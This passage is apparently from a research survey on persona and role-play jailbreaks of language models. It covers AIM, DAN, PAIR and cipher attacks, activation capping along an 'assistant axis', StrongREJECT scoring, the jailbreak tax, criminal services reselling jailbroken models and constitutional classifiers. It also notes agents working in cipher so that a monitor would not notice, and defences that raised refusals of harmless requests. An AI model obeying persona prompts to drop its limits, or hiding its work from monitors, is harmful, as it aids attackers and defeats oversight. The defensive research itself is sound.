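Morasso and colleagues then trained three small models on 300 of the working prompts, pairing each with a refusal that named the harmful goal and the tactic. They tested the models on 400 harmful prompts from another collection and 400 ordinary instructions. Training raised the share of harmful prompts the models caught from 26–36% to 96–100%. Judging by the paper's precision figures, the trained models also rejected roughly 3% to 6% of the ordinary instructions. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would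 lower that rate.

A fixed set of test prompts can't adapt to a defence, so the team ran the attack program again on the trained models. On Granite 3.3 8B, with Granite also writing the attacks, the success rate fell from 100% to 33.7%, and the program needed five times as many queries. Qwen 3.5 9B also improved a great deal. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B took two to four times as many queries but succeeded almost as often, although the model had caught at least 96% of the harmful prompts in the fixed test.

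### Trustworthy personas as a defence

A good persona might strengthen a model's refusals if a bad one can weaken them. Collu and colleagues tested this by putting either one trustworthy persona (a good Samaritan) or several at once in the model's standing instructions. They then tried jailbreak prompts that still worked at the time, 114 on GPT-3.5-turbo and 89 on Gemini-1.5-flash.

When instructed to behave like the Samaritan, GPT-3.5-turbo blocked 63 of the 114 jailbreaks (55%), and Gemini blocked 10 of 89 (11%). When the researchers borrowed the wording of their own attack and told the models to act as the Samaritan, GPT-3.5-turbo blocked 104 (91%) and Gemini blocked 25 (28%). Using several personas raised these figures slightly, to 106 (93%) and 33 (37%).

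The Samaritan also made Gemini less safe in some cases. Gemini had resisted 71 other jailbreaks without the Samaritan, but it gave harmful information in response to 20 of them with the first wording and 4 with the second. Collu and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes wrote the Samaritan into the jailbreak's story as another character, which left it with no authority over the plot. In other cases the story became safer, with a hero talking the villain out of the plan. The dangerous instructions that did appear tended to be more fictional and less informative.

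The Samaritan persona led ChatGPT to refuse to play the villain in the biography attack, though ChatGPT still answered some questions about what the villain would know. Gemini was easily persuaded to comply. An earlier version of the defence, a persona who strictly followed OpenAI's rules, refused even to describe a bad character, which the researchers thought too restrictive.

When a persona is only text in the instructions, an attacker can add more text, so two projects from 2026 put the defence into the model's weights instead. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* that prompting for good personas had brought only limited benefits. They describe an honest, kind character and train models on the answers it would give to personality and values questionnaires, plus a small number of refused jailbreaks. They report that this training led to fewer refusals of harmless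 requests than ordinary refusal training did, and to better resistance when an attacker supplies the opening words of the reply. The gains were more consistent on models without earlier instruction training than on finished chat models, which limits the method's value for products already in use.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, don't give the model a good character at all. They try to make its safety decisions the same whichever character it plays. Their program evolves harmful personas, much as Zhang and colleagues did, and then trains the model against them. Part of the training minimises this quantity:

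$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid p, q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a harmful request, $p$ is a persona, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for possible replies. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities with the persona differ from those without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over personas and requests. The training holds the persona-free probabilities fixed, so the model has to match its behaviour in character to its plain behaviour, not the reverse. The researchers report that attacks succeeded much less often on two small open models, which kept their general abilities.

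This part of the training can only copy the safety the model already has. If a model answers a harmful request when someone asks plainly, training it to respond the same way in character doesn't make it safer. The researchers therefore also train on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and add ordinary tasks so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

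## An experiment that located the Assistant character inside models

In January 2026, Christina Lu and four colleagues, three of them at Anthropic, published *The Assistant Axis*, which looks at what changes inside a model when it plays another character, whereas most studies of persona prompts judge them by the replies they produce. Lu's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the usual helpful assistant from most other characters. When they limited how far the activity could move along this direction, persona jailbreaks produced far fewer harmful replies.

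A model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to some property of the text.

### From 275 roles to one direction

The researchers studied three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked what the model thought of people who take credit for others' work. Each model also answered the questions as itself.

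Another model then checked whether each reply was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a position for each role, and did the same for the ordinary Assistant.

Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, that direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle.

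This direction seems to exist in some form before chat training. The researchers passed the same replies through the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, and found nearly the same main direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.93, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. This fits a broader theory published a month later. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Jack Lindsey worked on both papers, so the theory isn't an independent confirmation.

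### How far a reply is from the Assistant

For their measurements, the researchers used a simpler definition of the direction. They took the Assistant's average position and subtracted the average position of the roles the model had fully adopted. Scaled to length 1, the result is the assistant axis, $v$, and the projection $s$ measures how far along it a set of activations $h$ lies:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}} \rVert}, \qquad s = \langle h, v \rangle = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

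A high projection means that the activity resembles the Assistant's, and a low one means that it resembles role play. The axis points roughly the same way as the main direction from the first analysis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The researchers recommend the subtraction because the first analysis can fail. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, its main direction didn't clearly separate the Assistant from other characters.

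Suppose a model had only two activations per token. The Assistant's average is (4, 5) and the average of the other roles is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The Assistant's average has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the other roles' average has a projection of 1.4. Maya asks the family assistant to play her indiscreet butler, and the activations for his reply average (2, 1). Their projection is 2.0, close to the role-playing end.

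The researchers tracked this number through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. It stayed near the Assistant's usual level during coding help but fell when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own nature, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the number for the next reply.

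A jailbreak can therefore wear off. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the projection dropped as Qwen began to comply. The projection rose again when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

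### Holding the activations in range

To test jailbreaks on a larger scale, the researchers used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from Shah and colleagues' work on persona modulation. The three models gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. DeepSeek-V3 graded the replies, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

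The first intervention was steering, which adds a fixed amount of $v$ to the activations at every token. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies much rarer, though the model usually didn't refuse outright. When Llama played an extremist who wanted to disrupt polluting businesses, steering changed its advice from vandalism to boycotts and reports to regulators.

Constant steering also alters replies that need no correction. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

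$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the projection is already at or above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$, so the method sets a floor, despite its name. With a threshold of 5, the butler's projection of 2 falls short by 3. The formula adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves his activations from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4) and raises their projection to 5.

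Capping acts only along the axis, so a model can keep other features of a character. The capped Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legitimate alternatives.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama, applying it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They report that the best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's public summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Based on the jailbreaks' success rates before capping, even the larger reduction would leave about 26% to 35% of them working.

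The capped models did about as well as before on 3,112 test questions covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some of the tests. However, the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of test, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping preserves ability. None of the four tests covers fiction or role play, where keeping a model close to the Assistant seems most likely to do damage.

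### What the intervention shows about cause

The researchers also gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, recorded the projection of its reply onto the axis, and then asked it something harmful. Across 2,750 such openings, lower projections tended to precede more harmful answers, and the same held for the other models. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character's nature also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

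A correlation like this doesn't show that moving along the axis causes harmful replies. A villainous role might lower the projection and separately weaken refusals, in which case changing the projection wouldn't prevent harmful replies. Several other studies of personas offer mainly correlational evidence. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports correlations above 0.95 between an attack's success rate and how far personas shifted an old Llama 2 model along a direction linked to refusal, but its p-values imply that each correlation rests on only five data points. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that successful persona jailbreaks activate an "evil" direction in models that had been fine-tuned to have an evil character.

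Steering and capping provide stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same and only the activations change. Moving the activations towards the Assistant made harmful replies rarer, and moving them away made such replies slightly more common. Activity along the axis therefore influences whether these jailbreaks succeed.

Capping could reduce persona jailbreaks even if they don't work mainly by moving a model along this axis, because pushing a model towards the Assistant could make it more careful in general and so offset a weakness elsewhere. Some jailbreaks still work under capping, which also suggests that other mechanisms are involved.

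In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction in two small models for a compliant character, one that gives people whatever they ask for. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent or otherwise degraded, and only 42% actually complied. When they removed the compliant direction again two layers later, refusals recovered to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at that layer had no effect, so the recovery wasn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

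The compliant direction is almost at right angles to the assistant axis, with cosine similarities of 0.10 and 0.13 in the two models. A model could therefore become much more compliant while its projection on the assistant axis hardly changed, and capping that axis might not prevent this.

The character may also contribute fairly little to some role-play jailbreaks. When Chowdhury and colleagues added a persona to prompts that already had a fictional scenario and task instructions, harmful compliance rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Adding the task instructions to the scenario alone had raised it by 53.7 points. This fits the idea of competing objectives, in which detailed instructions to comply can work against refusal whatever character the model is playing.

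Their results also show how much damage internal edits can do. One edit that countered the effect of the fictional scenario increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Capping is more selective by design, but a test of general knowledge or mathematics wouldn't reveal this kind of damage.

### Other languages and longer sessions

In the most direct replication, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, so the axis doesn't depend on the exact list of roles.

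They also tried steering against AIM, the amoral-adviser prompt from 2023, translated into nine languages with 315 harmful requests in each. The share of replies that gave clear and useful help with the request fell from 51.1% to 22.9% when they steered towards the Assistant, and rose to 57.7% when they steered away. These effects are in the same direction as the original ones, but on a different jailbreak. Language models did the translation and the grading, and the researchers didn't have people check either.

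The same study found that capping has a serious limit in languages other than English. The researchers built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages, and the cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 languages, the ordinary Assistant's average projection on the English axis was below the threshold set for English. A cap with that threshold would therefore interfere with normal, harmless replies in all of them, most of all in languages with little text on the web. A provider would probably have to set the threshold separately for each language.

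*The Assistant Axis* found little persona drift in simulated coding chats, but this may not hold for longer sessions. Its chats lasted 15 turns at most, and *ContextEcho* (2026) found that a model's persona did drift in coding sessions of thousands of steps.

### Closed and reasoning models

Nobody has shown that these results extend to the leading closed models. Measuring or capping a projection requires access to the activations, which only their providers have. The three models in the original study were also much smaller than the leading ones, and none produced a reasoning trace, since the researchers had switched off Qwen's thinking mode.

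There is some reason to expect a similar axis in larger models, since it appeared in three models from three companies and seems to originate in the first round of training, which all chat models go through. It is less certain that controlling one direction would be enough. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that no single direction accounts for refusal in OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss, where refusal is spread across the trace. Refusal and the Assistant character aren't the same thing, but an intervention on one direction could run into the same problem.

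A provider of a closed model could apply capping on its own servers, where users can't remove it, though the researchers say that making it practical for products is an open challenge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the cap out, because it is part of the software that runs the weights.

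## Whether jailbroken answers are accurate and usable

A model can comply with a harmful request, in the sense of not refusing it, without giving a usable answer. A usable answer would help someone do what they asked about, so it usually has to be specific and, if it gives instructions, correct. Many of the success rates in the studies of DAN and of automated personas measure something closer to compliance.

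A jailbroken reply can seem more usable than it is when a paper quotes only the start. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and they printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Bowen, Emmons and colleagues repeated the test in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024), GPT-4's reply opened in the same alarming way, but the rest was so vague that it could have described almost any craft project, with steps for planning, gathering materials, assembling and testing.

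### The StrongREJECT questions

That experience led the same group, at the University of California, Berkeley, to build a stricter test. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents 313 forbidden questions and a grader for the answers.

They wrote 70% of the questions themselves because the existing collections had obvious faults. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. One of the questions that Shen and colleagues generated is whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", but it lists no symptoms, so no model could answer it usefully, jailbroken or not. The new set covers illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence and sexual content. It leaves out political lobbying, which had inflated the success rates reported in 2023.

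Souly and colleagues also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so graders can check the replies and publishing them does little damage. But a perfect score means roughly that the model did as well as a person could by searching for an hour, so the test can't show whether a jailbreak gives people dangerous knowledge that they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

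### How the score works

The grader is itself a language model, GPT-4o mini in most of the paper's tests. It reads the question and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A program rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them:

$$\text{score} = (1 - r) \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4} + \frac{c-1}{4}\right)$$

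Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ is the rating for convincingness.

Suppose Maya's butler tells her that something is happening at the house on Saturday evening and that she should dress up. The grader doesn't call this a refusal and gives it 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. The rescaled ratings are 0.75 and 0.5, so the score is 0.625. If the butler instead spends a paragraph boasting that he has never kept a secret, the score is 0, because the grader is instructed to count a reply with no helpful information as a refusal.

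Suppose the butler wrongly says, confidently and in great detail, that the party is on Friday at nine. A grader that doesn't know the real time could give him 5 and 5, for a perfect score of 1. The instructions tell the grader to consider errors before it rates a reply, but it can only account for errors it recognises.

Warnings don't lower the score unless they spoil a text that the user wanted to pass off as genuine. This suits a test of usability, since a reader can ignore a warning.

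### Agreement with human graders

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to questions combined with 17 jailbreaks. The raters were told to imagine that they wanted the harmful outcome, judge how much each reply would help them, and look up factual claims. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the three ordinary models tested, so the researchers added Dolphin, an open model trained to stop refusing, so that the sample would include some really harmful replies.

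The next table compares five graders with the median human rating for each reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Grader | Average overestimate | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
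| GPT-4 Judge, a rating of harmfulness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching did worse than exaggerate. It tended to put the less useful jailbreaks ahead of the more useful ones.

StrongREJECT's accuracy comes largely from scoring worthless replies low. The published averages imply that people gave the lowest possible rating to about three quarters of the sample, and StrongREJECT scored those replies 0.04 on average. For replies that people rated at least somewhat harmful, its typical error was 0.20. A score for a single reply is therefore rough, and averages over many replies are more reliable.

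The gap between compliance and content also appears in newer work. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on small open models. Phrase matching counted 68.3% of all cases as successes, while the model Qwen3-30B, using the StrongREJECT instructions, counted 26.8%. Nobody has compared that version of the grader with human ratings, so it is unclear how accurate the 26.8% figure is.

### How role-play jailbreaks scored

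Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The set included several personas: AIM (the amoral adviser from 2023), an "evil confidant", and two prompts that invoke a supposed developer mode. Most of the jailbreaks did badly, and Bowen and colleagues report that many with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on these models. Excluding two methods in which a second model writes the attack, the highest score on GPT-4o was 0.37, so none of the fixed personas can have scored higher.

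AIM had once done much better. In the first version of the paper, which used 346 questions and older models, Souly and colleagues found that every jailbreak scored under 0.5 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, except AIM on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. There, AIM produced specific and convincing answers to questions the model would normally refuse. Its score dropped to 0 on the November version, which matches what Shen and colleagues saw when the prompts they had collected stopped working.

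The AIM prompt remains a reference point. The UK AI Security Institute maintains a version of the *StrongREJECT* test in Inspect Evals, and AIM is the only jailbreak built into it. Users have to supply any others they want to test.

The two automated methods were the most effective. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request until the target gives a useful answer, often using role play or a fictional scenario. In PAP, the attacking model turns the request into a persuasive appeal, such as an appeal to logic or authority. The best of these attacks averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o. Trying all 37 jailbreaks on every question and keeping the best reply each time would have given an average of 0.95. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the results show that pretending could produce concrete unsafe content, at least when a program fitted the story to the request. Role play was only one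 of PAIR's tactics, so we can't attribute its whole score to pretending.

### Jailbreaks that make answers worse

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks often lower the quality of a model's answers. A normal model's score on forbidden questions can't show this, because it depends on both the model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well. They ran two experiments that separated willingness from ability.

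In one experiment, the researchers tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers forbidden questions anyway, so any jailbreak that lowered its score must have made the answer worse. In the first version of the paper, adding a jailbreak almost always lowered the score. Scores fell nearly to zero when the question was written in a code or a rare language that Dolphin couldn't read. They fell moderately when the jailbreak added instructions that Dolphin understood, such as writing a poem first or formatting the answer as a Wikipedia article.

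In the other experiment, the researchers applied jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4 normally got 78% right. When each letter in the question was shifted along the alphabet, it got 35%, even though the researchers excluded replies that didn't pick one of the options. Every variant of the Base64 attack cut the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to below 15%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of those replies probably contained no valid choice.

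The researchers describe a tradeoff between willingness and capability, in which the jailbreaks that best avoid refusals tend to damage the answers most. The evidence for a general tradeoff is weaker than the evidence for the damage. The researchers measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, and a garbled reply contains none. An encoding that makes the model produce nonsense therefore scores very well on avoiding refusals and badly on quality, so the measurement method creates part of the pattern. PAIR and PAP are also exceptions to the pattern.

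### The jailbreak tax

None of this directly measures whether a jailbroken answer to a dangerous question is correct. Checking would take an expert and, in some cases, an experiment too dangerous to run. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbreaking the models.

The researchers made models refuse questions in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on biology or mathematics, and gave others extra training to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded school maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking. Because odd wording might confuse a model even without a jailbreak, they also wrote a parallel set about things such as unicorns and potions. They kept a dangerous-sounding problem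 only if the model could solve its unicorn version.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions the unrestricted model gets right. JailUtil is the share the jailbroken model gets right among the questions it answers, so refusals don't affect the jailbreak tax. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems and solves 63% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is (0.90 − 0.63) / 0.90, or 30%.

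The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. PAIR cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by up to 91% when the model had the standing instruction, and the largest loss in the study was 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only slightly, as did retraining the model to stop refusing. How often an attack got an answer was almost unrelated to how good the answer was. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method called TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, while the various attacks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

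One of the study's examples shows that a fluent answer can be misleading. A word problem compares what two workers earn after a series of raises, and a reworded version turns their cargo into contraband. The model got the correct answer to the harmless version, 20 kilograms. Under a jailbreak, it explained its reasoning on the reworded version in detail but applied the raises wrongly and got 7.

PAIR looks like one of the best attacks in one study and the worst in the other. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. PAIR rewrites the context of a request, and a small change can ruin a maths problem while leaving a request for a deceptive email intact. Scoring may also contribute, because StrongREJECT gives credit for convincing answers that might be wrong. The two studies used different questions and partly different models, so comparing them can't show how much each factor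 matters.

How much the jailbreak tax improves safety depends on the type of harm. A bigoted post or fake news story can do damage without being accurate, so a model that writes slightly worse ones is hardly safer. But one wrong step in technical instructions may make the whole answer useless, or dangerous to the person who follows it.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

If jailbreaking reduced accuracy just as much in stronger models, that loss would give some lasting protection. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the loss did not shrink with size. Newer results on Claude models suggest that it does shrink as models become more capable.

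Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic. They used five sets of harmless but difficult science questions, mostly in biology, as a stand-in for dangerous ones. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Two of the test sets show the trend:

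| Model | GPQA Diamond, without and with jailbreaks | WMDP Bio, without and with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% |

GPQA Diamond requires a lot of reasoning, while WMDP Bio mostly tests recall. Even the 7.7% average loss overstates the typical loss, because most of it comes from one test on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without jailbreaks.

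Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could read some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Personas need no decoding, and for jailbreaks based on role play or planted instructions, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and generally stayed below 10% in the stronger models. One attack that still caused a large loss in every model combines a DAN-style assistant with a word cipher, and the cipher is more likely than the persona to be the cause.

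This contradicts Nikolić and colleagues less directly than it seems to. All 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested are fixed templates or automatically found strings placed around the question, and none uses another model to rewrite it, as PAIR does. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Rewriting attacks could still make strong models' answers less accurate, but the study gives no reason to expect that an ordinary persona prompt would.

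A request to reply with only the answer would, if it really prevented reasoning, make many answers to hard questions wrong but barely affect simple facts. Without any jailbreak, the models averaged 53.7% on GPQA Diamond when they had to answer immediately, against 78.5% with the best of the ten approaches. On WMDP Bio, the figures were 85.8% and 86.9%. A reasoning model that still writes a trace before answering would probably lose much less accuracy.

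Jailbreaks may hurt performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training open-ended biology tasks that involved searching the web and delegating to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. Some of that drop was artificial, because the attacker wanted the agents to keep working in cipher so that a monitor wouldn't notice. But the four jailbreaks without ciphers also lowered the score by more than 10% each, though a better-adapted attack might lower it less.

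The study covers one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks don't get past the classifier safeguards that Anthropic now uses. It shows what an attacker would get after bypassing them. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbroken answers being poor as a safety measure. Their case is strong for questions with short answers, where Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the best attack on those safeguards.

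### What criminals buy

Laboratory tests can show that a jailbroken model can help with a harmful task, but not whether anyone has used one to do harm. In 2024, Souly and colleagues knew of no real-world damage from jailbreaks beyond minor embarrassment for technology companies. Evidence from criminal markets has grown since then, though most of it concerns demand rather than harm done.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 conversations about AI on cybercrime forums, collected over seven months, and found growing curiosity about how to exploit it. Sophos, a security company, has seen forum users trade prompt templates and discuss role-play as a way around safeguards. Sellers have also built products on role-play prompts. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, a tool that appeared on BreachForums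 in February 2025 seems to have been Grok with instructions to play a character and bypass its safeguards.

A more recent example is Kriminal.ai, an ordinary website that advertises an AI with no filters. Its operators had denied selling a jailbroken version of someone else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers, which lists Grok as the main engine for all chats. ThreatDown also found that the operators add text to every request telling the model that it is Kriminal and should disregard its limits, so the site is selling access to Grok through an unrestricted-persona prompt. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) dates the finding to 19 August.

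Subscriptions run from $12.99 to $99 a month. The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If those figures are accurate, few people can have used it heavily. The site also claimed to answer 99% of questions, but that figure measures compliance, not whether the answers work. ThreatDown, which sells security products, reports no victims and no test of harmful output. Its findings are good evidence that somebody thought a jailbreak was worth reselling, but only weak evidence that customers got anything dangerous.

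*Devil's advocate?* by Sophos, summarised in Markovic (2026), *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, examines a service called Luciferus. An advertisement on the forum Exploit on 24 August offered a model without ethical restrictions for $35 to $75 a month, although the service's own website listed lower prices. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The service appeals to buyers because a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude stops working when the provider fixes the weakness, whereas nobody can patch a model that the seller runs.

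Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it returned source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so their test shows that Luciferus complies with a request for malware, but not whether the malware works. The test also provides little evidence about harm in practice, since Sophos hasn't linked the service to an attack.

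The same caution applies to this market in general. Rapid7 writes that there are few independent checks of the abilities of GhostGPT, a similar tool sold through Telegram, and that the tool is mainly evidence of what buyers want. ReliaQuest, which also monitors criminal forums, finds that most actors abuse existing models and now discuss purpose-built criminal ones less often.

A service like Luciferus may also avoid the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining a model to stop refusing reduced its accuracy only slightly, and a seller can retrain any open-weight model this way. The quality of the answers then depends mostly on how capable the underlying model is.

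## Classifiers that judge the content whatever the framing

Refusal training, good personas and activation capping are all meant to change how the answering model behaves. A provider can also leave that model unchanged and run a second model, called a classifier safeguard, alongside it. The classifier estimates how likely the user's request and the reply are to contain prohibited material, and blocks the exchange if the estimate is too high.

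Suppose Omar adds a classifier to the family assistant. Maya asks the assistant to play her indiscreet butler, and in that role it mentions Saturday at seven. The classifier only checks whether that line gives away the party. It has no role to maintain, so it can block the line. A model that only labels text faces far less of the conflict between competing objectives that persona prompts exploit.

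The same classifier should catch the party in PartyBot's invented notes. The bare reply "seven" is harder to catch, because it looks harmless without Maya's question. A similar weakness led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers.

### From written rules to training data

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. This is separate from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude's general behaviour. The version for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing or weaponising certain chemicals, and lists what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry or the properties of cleaning products.

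A language model that complies with any request then writes example questions for each category and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each new version keeps the original label, so the classifier learns that a prohibited question is still prohibited inside a story or in another language.

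The rules about harmless content also help stop attacks. The researchers set the blocking threshold so that the system rarely interrupts ordinary conversations. A classifier that mistakes homework questions for weapons requests needs a more lenient threshold, which lets more attacks through. Adding examples from the harmless-content rules improved robustness by more than 40%.

The first version used two classifiers. One read the user's input and was instructed to watch for harmful requests disguised as role-play, but not to be overzealous. The other scored the reply after every token and cut it off if the score passed the threshold. The user had already seen everything before the cut. In a check on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 of the replies that the output classifier cut off had already revealed something harmful.

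### Testing the first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its work, describes a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

The researchers had removed prompts that failed on a model without safety training, and the rest included many of the strongest known attacks, so the 86% doesn't show how often an ordinary jailbreak worked. But compliance alone didn't count as a success. A reply had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including two distinct harmful ones, so this test is closer to the usefulness scores discussed earlier.

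Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts that people had written to break an earlier prototype. These succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because people had reworded the questions so much that even a model without safety training no longer gave the harmful answer.

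The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

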